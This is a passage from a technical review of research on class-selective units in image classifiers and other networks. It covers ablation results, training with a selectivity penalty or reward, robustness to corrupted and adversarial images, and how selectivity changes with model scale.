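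In all four networks, deleting the units that were both most selective and most active did the most damage. In AlexNet and VGG16, few other groups mattered much. Hayne and colleagues suggest that earlier correlations were so weak because selectivity alone doesn't separate strongly active units, which the network uses, from weakly active ones, which it hardly uses.

The size and location of the damage varied from class to class. Deleting the critical group in AlexNet's third convolutional layer pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places out of 1,000. "Junco", a bird, never fell by more than 60 places, and its most important group was in the last hidden layer.

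Hayne and colleagues also trained simple linear classifiers to recognize a class from each group's activations. The classifiers worked well on units that responded less to the class than to others, yet deleting those units had no effect on the network's ability to identify the class. A group of units can therefore contain information about a class without the network depending on that group to identify it.

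A unit can also score high on selectivity but detect its class poorly, as Gale and colleagues showed with the butterfly unit in AlexNet's fc6. Another unit, in fc7, has a selectivity index of 0.9 for Monarch butterflies, and Monarchs make up 97 percent of the 60 images that activate it most. But at least one non-Monarch image activates the unit more strongly than 92 percent of the Monarch images do, and no other unit they tested did better on this measure.

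A stricter threshold does not solve the problem. If the fc6 unit's threshold admits only the 60 images that activate it most strongly, it excludes almost all false alarms but admits only 59 of the 1,241 Monarchs.

Different measures can assign different classes to the same unit. Gale and colleagues generated artificial images that strongly activated each unit and asked people whether the images had an object in common. At least 80 percent of participants saw a common object for 59.3 percent of output units, but for only 4.3 percent of conv5 units and 3.1 percent of fc6 units. People described the images for one conv5 unit as dogs, and the photograph that activated it most showed a retriever, but the unit's preferred class by the selectivity index was "monitor".

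Gale and colleagues examined the top-scoring units that Network Dissection labels as bus detectors in three newer networks. They found that each unit responded more to buses on average, but also strongly to many other things.

These findings are compatible with the ablation results of Zhou and colleagues. A unit may respond to a feature that is more common in bedrooms than elsewhere, and the network may combine it with many other imperfect indicators. Removing the unit then lowers accuracy on bedrooms more than on other classes, even though the unit alone could not identify a bedroom. Gale and colleagues interpret this class-specific loss of accuracy as evidence of a weak association between units and categories.

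### Early and late in training

Most ablation studies examine only finished networks. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues ablated units throughout the training of ResNet-50 on ImageNet (*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, 2023). The network has four successive modules, each containing many convolutional layers. They removed units from one module at a time, either from most to least selective or at random.

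In the first three modules, removing selective units did less damage than removing random ones at every stage of training. In the last module, it did more damage. This is consistent with Amjad and colleagues' view that depth has to be taken into account, but it limits their result, because ranking units within one part of a large convolutional network does not always make the selective ones look important.

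Average selectivity rose sharply at the start of training, then fell within a few epochs in the first three modules but stayed high in the last. Removing selective units from the first and third modules also did more harm in those early epochs than later. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that all layers initially learn crude class-specific shortcuts and that later layers pass them along. As training continues, the network develops better features and depends less on the shortcuts. Some selective units in the early layers of a trained network may therefore be left over from early training, when the network relied more on the shortcuts.

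### Ablation studies of 2025 and 2026

Recent studies often remove groups of units, or directions that combine units, instead of single units. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) identifies sets of connected units that together represent a visual concept in vision transformers. Removing these sets lowered accuracy by 33.85 percentage points, while removing the same number of units at random lowered it by 0.81. Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap between chosen and random sets of units in AlexNet.

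Groups of selective units also matter in networks that learn without class labels. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports that silencing face-selective units in such a network impaired recognition most for the categories that activated those units most, with a correlation of about −0.6 between activation and the change in recognition. Silencing face-selective units in the first five layers also weakened the response to faces in the sixth, so units with similar preferences in different layers appear to work together. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) finds that removing selective units from an audio model caused class-specific damage, while removing random units had little or no effect.

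A classifier can do without a single direction even when researchers chose that direction for its meaning. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) removed eight features, one at a time, from the internal activations of an aircraft classifier. The strongest form of removal lowered the score of the correct class by 0.098 on average and changed none of the predictions. With the other scores unchanged, a drop of that size reduces the odds of the correct answer by about 9 percent. Covering the corresponding regions of the images had a much larger effect. The classifier apparently used the information in those regions but spread it over several features and positions, so the small effect of removing one feature doesn't show that the information was unimportant.

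Removing units that track one class can also hurt other classes more than that class. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) found this in the deeper half of a vision transformer, after removing groups of hidden units whose activity rose and fell with a particular class. The study attributes the result to features in late layers that are strongly active but inhibit the output. It also groups units by their contributions to the output, because activations alone do not show whether units support a class or count against it.

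The L1 norm predicted damage better than selectivity did, but it is also an imperfect guide to importance. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested weight size at a finer scale in *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* by removing individual connections from networks trained on CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. At most 25 percent of the largest tenth of the weights were also in the most important tenth, compared with the 10 percent expected by chance.

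Chen and colleagues also removed the largest tenth of the weights and retrained the rest, but accuracy stayed 10 to 20 percent below its original level. Almost all of this lasting loss came from removing a narrow band around the largest 0.1 percent. When they removed other bands of large weights, the networks recovered almost fully. These results concern single connections, and a unit has many, so they cannot show how well the total size of a unit's weights predicts its importance.

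## Training networks to be more or less selective

Ablating a unit shows what a trained network loses without it, but not whether the network had to learn it. During training, the other weights adjust to the unit's presence. If removing a bed detector makes a classifier fail on bedrooms, a network that never had a bed detector might have learned to recognize bedrooms another way. The result is also inconclusive if removing a unit does no harm, because other units may duplicate it or it may have been useful only earlier in training. Leavitt and Morcos therefore controlled selectivity during training and compared the resulting networks.

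Dropout can't control selectivity without also changing other aspects of training. Its effect on selectivity seems to depend on the rate and the layer, and it also slows memorization, adds noise to the weight updates and penalizes large contributions from single units. If a network with dropout is more accurate than one without, any of these effects could be the reason. Batch normalization has the same drawback, since it also changes the speed and stability of training.

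### Adding selectivity to the loss

Leavitt and Morcos added the class selectivity index to the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = cross-entropy − α · S

S is the network's mean selectivity, and α is a weight that the experimenter chooses. A negative α penalizes selectivity, a positive α rewards it, and α = 0 gives ordinary training. For example, if the cross-entropy is 2.0 and S is 0.35, the loss at α = −1 is 2.35. Training can lower it to 2.22 by reducing S to 0.22 if the cross-entropy stays at 2.0. At α = 1 the loss is 1.65, and training can lower it by making units more selective.

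S is the index averaged over the feature maps in each convolutional layer, then averaged over the layers. In ResNet18, the late layers have eight times as many maps as the early ones, so a single average over all maps would mostly reflect the late layers. S excludes the output layer because its units have to be class-selective.

During training, the class means come from the current batch of images, so batches must be large when there are many classes. For Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, Leavitt and Morcos used batches of 4,096, or about 20 images per class. They trained 20 networks with different random seeds at each setting.

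### Accuracy with less selectivity

All three architectures could lose most of their selectivity at little or no cost in accuracy.

| Network and dataset | Normal selectivity | Reduced selectivity | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None |
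| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | About −2 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | About 0.07 | −0.5 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | About −1 |

ResNet18 gained the most at α = −1, where its accuracy rose from 51.57 to 53.60 percent. Stronger penalties gradually removed the gain, and at α = −3 accuracy was back at the baseline. Once selectivity fell below about 0.10, accuracy kept falling.

The improvement occurred on only one of the two datasets, so it is weaker evidence than the small losses in accuracy, and it doesn't show that selective units normally do harm. But a network that classifies CIFAR-10 almost as well with a mean selectivity of 0.01 doesn't need units that strongly favor one class.

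### Accuracy with more selectivity

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three architectures, even at the smallest weight tested, α = 0.1. ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25 percent at α = 5. With a regularization weight of 2, ResNet18 was about 6 percent more accurate when training penalized selectivity than when it rewarded it.

Leavitt and Morcos tested two other explanations for this damage. The first was that rewarding selectivity killed units, leaving a smaller working network. ResNet20 did have more dead units as α rose. They retrained it with leaky ReLUs, which keep units from dying by letting a small part of a negative sum through. This left no dead units, but accuracy still collapsed.

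The second explanation for the drop in accuracy was that units became selective by responding to almost no images. This cannot explain the drop in ResNet20 at α = 0.7, where accuracy had already fallen by 5 percent but most units still responded to more than 80 percent of the images.

### Did selectivity move to combinations of units?

A network could satisfy the penalty by rotating its activations. Each unit would then respond to a mixture of classes, while weighted sums of units stayed as selective as before. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways.

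The first check used canonical correlation analysis, which finds weighted sums of units in one network that match weighted sums in another. Two layers that differ only by a rotation have a distance of zero. Networks with different random seeds never match exactly, so the baseline was the distance between networks trained with the same penalty. The distance between penalized and ordinary networks grew with the penalty, and it exceeded the baseline at every strength in ResNet20 and at all but the weakest in ResNet18. Rotation alone therefore cannot explain the change, though it could explain part of it.

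The second check measured how much selectivity remained in combinations of units.

1. Record a layer's activations on the validation images.
2. Search for the rotation of the layer's axes that gives the highest mean selectivity.
3. Apply that rotation to the activations on the test images and calculate the index along each new axis.

This search recovered less selectivity as the penalty increased. It would have recovered the same amount from every network if the penalty had only hidden selectivity, so the penalty also reduced the selectivity of weighted sums.

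These checks help with another loophole, which is that a network can lower a unit's index by raising its activation by the same amount for every image. A unit with an activation of 5 for cats and 0 for everything else has an index of 1. If its activation rises by 10 for every image, the means become 15 and 10 and the index drops to 0.2, although the unit separates cats from the rest as well as before and the next layer's bias can cancel the extra 10. The rotation search removes such offsets by subtracting the lowest value along each axis before calculating the index. Leavitt and Morcos also measured precision, which offsets don't affect because it depends only on which images activate a unit most. The penalty lowered precision too. Offsets may still account for part of the fall in the index, especially where it came close to zero.

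The exceptions were the last two convolutional layers, where the search recovered about the same selectivity regardless of the penalty's strength. Leavitt and Morcos attribute this to the nearby output layer, which calculates each class score as a weighted sum of the features it receives. Those features must therefore contain directions that separate the classes, even if no single unit does. In these two layers, the penalty apparently changed how selectivity was distributed among units more than how much there was overall.

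Penalizing selectivity in only some layers supported the same distinction between early and late layers. Reducing selectivity in the first three layers improved ResNet18's accuracy and made little difference to ResNet20's. Reducing it in the last three raised ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point, and only over a narrow range of penalties, while ResNet20's accuracy fell. But rewarding selectivity in the last three layers also lowered accuracy, immediately and in both networks.

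### Corrupted and attacked images

In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), the same two researchers again used the selectivity regularizer, this time testing the networks on altered images. Networks with lower selectivity were more robust to natural corruptions such as noise and blur.

The effect reversed for adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to cause a mistake. Networks with higher selectivity better resisted two attacks that use the gradient, which measures how each pixel affects the network's error. The fast gradient sign method changes the image in one step, and projected gradient descent does so in many small steps.

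Training networks for robustness also changed their selectivity. AugMix, a training method that mixes altered copies of each image to prepare a network for corruptions, lowered selectivity, while training on images attacked by projected gradient descent raised it. But selectivity had no effect on accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, so lower selectivity doesn't help with every kind of difficult image.

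They connect the difference to dimensionality, the number of independent directions along which a layer's activations vary. Less selective networks had higher dimensionality in their early layers, and attacks raised dimensionality more than corruptions did. A representation that varies in more directions may give an attacker more ways to change the network's answer.

Other methods of making units specialize have also improved robustness. *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (2020) adds a learned matrix, called a gate, that links filters to classes. Penalties keep most of the links near zero, so each filter serves few classes. The study reports better interpretability and robustness, so the harm from the selectivity reward may depend on how training produces selective units. The gate controls which classes a filter serves, while the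 reward pushes up the selectivity index of every feature map in every convolutional layer.

Training with wrong labels provides weaker evidence. *Beyond Interpretability* (2024) trained a classifier with 90 percent noisy labels on top of a fixed image encoder. For boathouses, the most accurate class, the feature with the largest weight responded to images of one class, while for jeans, the least accurate class, it responded to a mixture of classes. This compares only the two extreme classes, and boathouses may be easier to recognize, which could explain both the selective feature and the high accuracy.

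### Selective units early in training

A trained network may not need selective units that it needed while learning. Ranadive and colleagues tested this by applying the same regularizer at different stages of training in ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They penalized selectivity only in the first three of the network's four modules, because the last one clearly needs it.

A strong penalty on selectivity (α = −20) from the start of training prevented the initial surge in selectivity, and the network learned significantly less well. When the same penalty began at epoch 5, accuracy was almost the same as in an ordinary network, and starting it at any of epochs 1 to 4 did about as little harm. The sensitive period was therefore the first pass through the training images, and most of the rise in selectivity came within the first 2,000 batches of that pass. ResNet18 and ResNet34 also did worse when the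 penalty began at the start rather than at epoch 5.

Ranadive and colleagues proposed that all layers first learn the same crude, nearly linear shortcuts. In support, they found that the activations of the first module closely resembled those of the last module and the output layer during the first few epochs, then became much less similar. This finding fits their explanation but doesn't establish that the shortcuts make the penalty harmful.

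The strength of the penalty also matters. Guessing at random among 1,000 classes gives a cross-entropy of ln 1,000, or 6.9. At α = −20, a mean selectivity of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss, nearly as much as random guessing does. An untrained network can reduce this loss by making its units uninformative, but a network trained for several epochs already has useful features to rearrange. At α = −1, applying the penalty from the beginning of training made little difference.

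A network penalized for selectivity during only the first four epochs caught up with the ordinary network by about epoch 20. A network penalized from the start and throughout training was still behind after 60 epochs. Suppressing selectivity early therefore delays learning, but the deficit lasts only if the suppression continues.

Rewarding selectivity in the first epochs didn't help either, even for a single epoch at α = 1. The network seems to need some class selectivity at the start, but no more than it develops by itself.

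These results qualify Leavitt and Morcos's conclusion but don't overturn it. Leavitt and Morcos applied mild penalties throughout training, which left some selectivity in place. Ranadive and colleagues show that strong suppression is safe only after learning has started. They also found no clear benefit at α = −1, the setting that had raised ResNet18's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by two points. The comparison isn't exact, because Ranadive and colleagues didn't penalize selectivity in the last module and ran most of these tests for only 20 epochs, but it gives reason to doubt that lower selectivity generally improves accuracy.

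### Selectivity in larger models

The networks in these experiments are small by current standards. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied language models with up to 30 billion weights and vision models with up to 5 billion. They divided units into two groups by whether a similar unit exists in another model.

To find these shared units, which they call Rosetta neurons, they ran the same inputs through two separately trained models and correlated every unit in one with every unit in the other. A pair counted only if each unit was the other's closest match. The number of shared units grew roughly as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction is about 40 percent as large.

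The shared units also became more selective as models grew, while the others became less selective or stayed unselective. In language models, Dravid and colleagues measured whether a unit's outgoing weights favored a small set of words. In vision models, they gave GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated each unit most and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. As a check, they asked it to predict which of ten new images would activate the unit. Its predictions were right 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

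They explain the divergence as competition for limited space. Suppose feature r has importance w_r, and s_r measures how cleanly a single unit represents it. The model then maximizes

Σ w_r · log(1 + s_r), with Σ s_r ≤ κN

where κN is a budget that grows with the number of units. The logarithm makes each further improvement to a clean feature worth less. If importance falls with rank as r^(−β), where β is greater than 1, the number of cleanly represented features grows as N^(1/β) and their average cleanness as N^(1 − 1/β). With β = 5/3, ten times as many units gives four times as many clean features, each about 2.5 times as clean. The remaining features share units.

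Dravid and colleagues used a single shared unit in a language model to pick JavaScript out of a collection of code in six languages. Its F1 score was 0.98, where 1 means that it found all the JavaScript and nothing else. A unit without a match in the other model, also chosen for responding to JavaScript, scored 0.09. A single unit in a large model can therefore be a highly reliable detector, unlike the imprecise butterfly units in AlexNet. However, they chose the shared unit because it was the strongest JavaScript candidate, so its score is weak evidence about typical units.

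This doesn't show that larger image classifiers have more class-selective units, because the discriminative vision models learned from captions or from images alone, and none of the measures was the class selectivity index. A unit that responds only to stripes would count as responding to one feature, although stripes occur in many classes. The study also didn't test whether the models needed their shared units, so it doesn't contradict the regularization experiments. DINOv3, a vision model whose training constrains its intermediate features, was an exception to the growth in shared units and had no clear trend.

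The closest evidence for classifiers trained on labels comes from Ranadive and colleagues, who found similar mean selectivity in trained ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 networks. It was about 0.7 in the last module, 0.4 in the third, and 0.2 to 0.3 in the first two. These networks cover a small range of sizes, and the average could stay constant while some units became more selective and others less. No one appears to have checked for this with the class selectivity index.

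Studies in which people interpret units give no reason to expect larger models to have clearer units on average. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine models and found that scale alone did not make models more interpretable. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six vision transformers and found that general-purpose models were less interpretable than label-trained models of the same size. Results from general-purpose models may therefore be a poor guide to classifiers.

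### Combining the penalty with dropout

No published study seems to have varied the selectivity penalty and the dropout rate together, or measured cumulative ablation curves in networks trained with the penalty. Leavitt and Morcos measured accuracy and selectivity but not tolerance to unit removal. Ranadive and colleagues removed units progressively, but only from networks trained without the penalty. Dreyer and colleagues come closest to comparing the two kinds of training. They tried dropout and a penalty on the number of active units as ways to make units easier to interpret, but neither method controls class selectivity directly.

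The missing experiment matters because selectivity and reliance on single units can vary separately. A unit that responds to many classes would have a low selectivity index, but it could supply most of the output, and the network would fail without it. Twenty identical cat detectors would each have an index of 1, yet removing one would barely affect the network's performance.

A suitable experiment would train the same convolutional network at several values of α, with and without channel dropout, and then remove feature maps in random order. If less selective networks tolerated more removal at the same dropout rate and similar accuracy, selectivity would probably be a cause of fragility. If only the dropout rate affected how much removal the networks tolerated, the low selectivity and high robustness that Morcos and colleagues found with batch normalization would more likely be separate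 effects.
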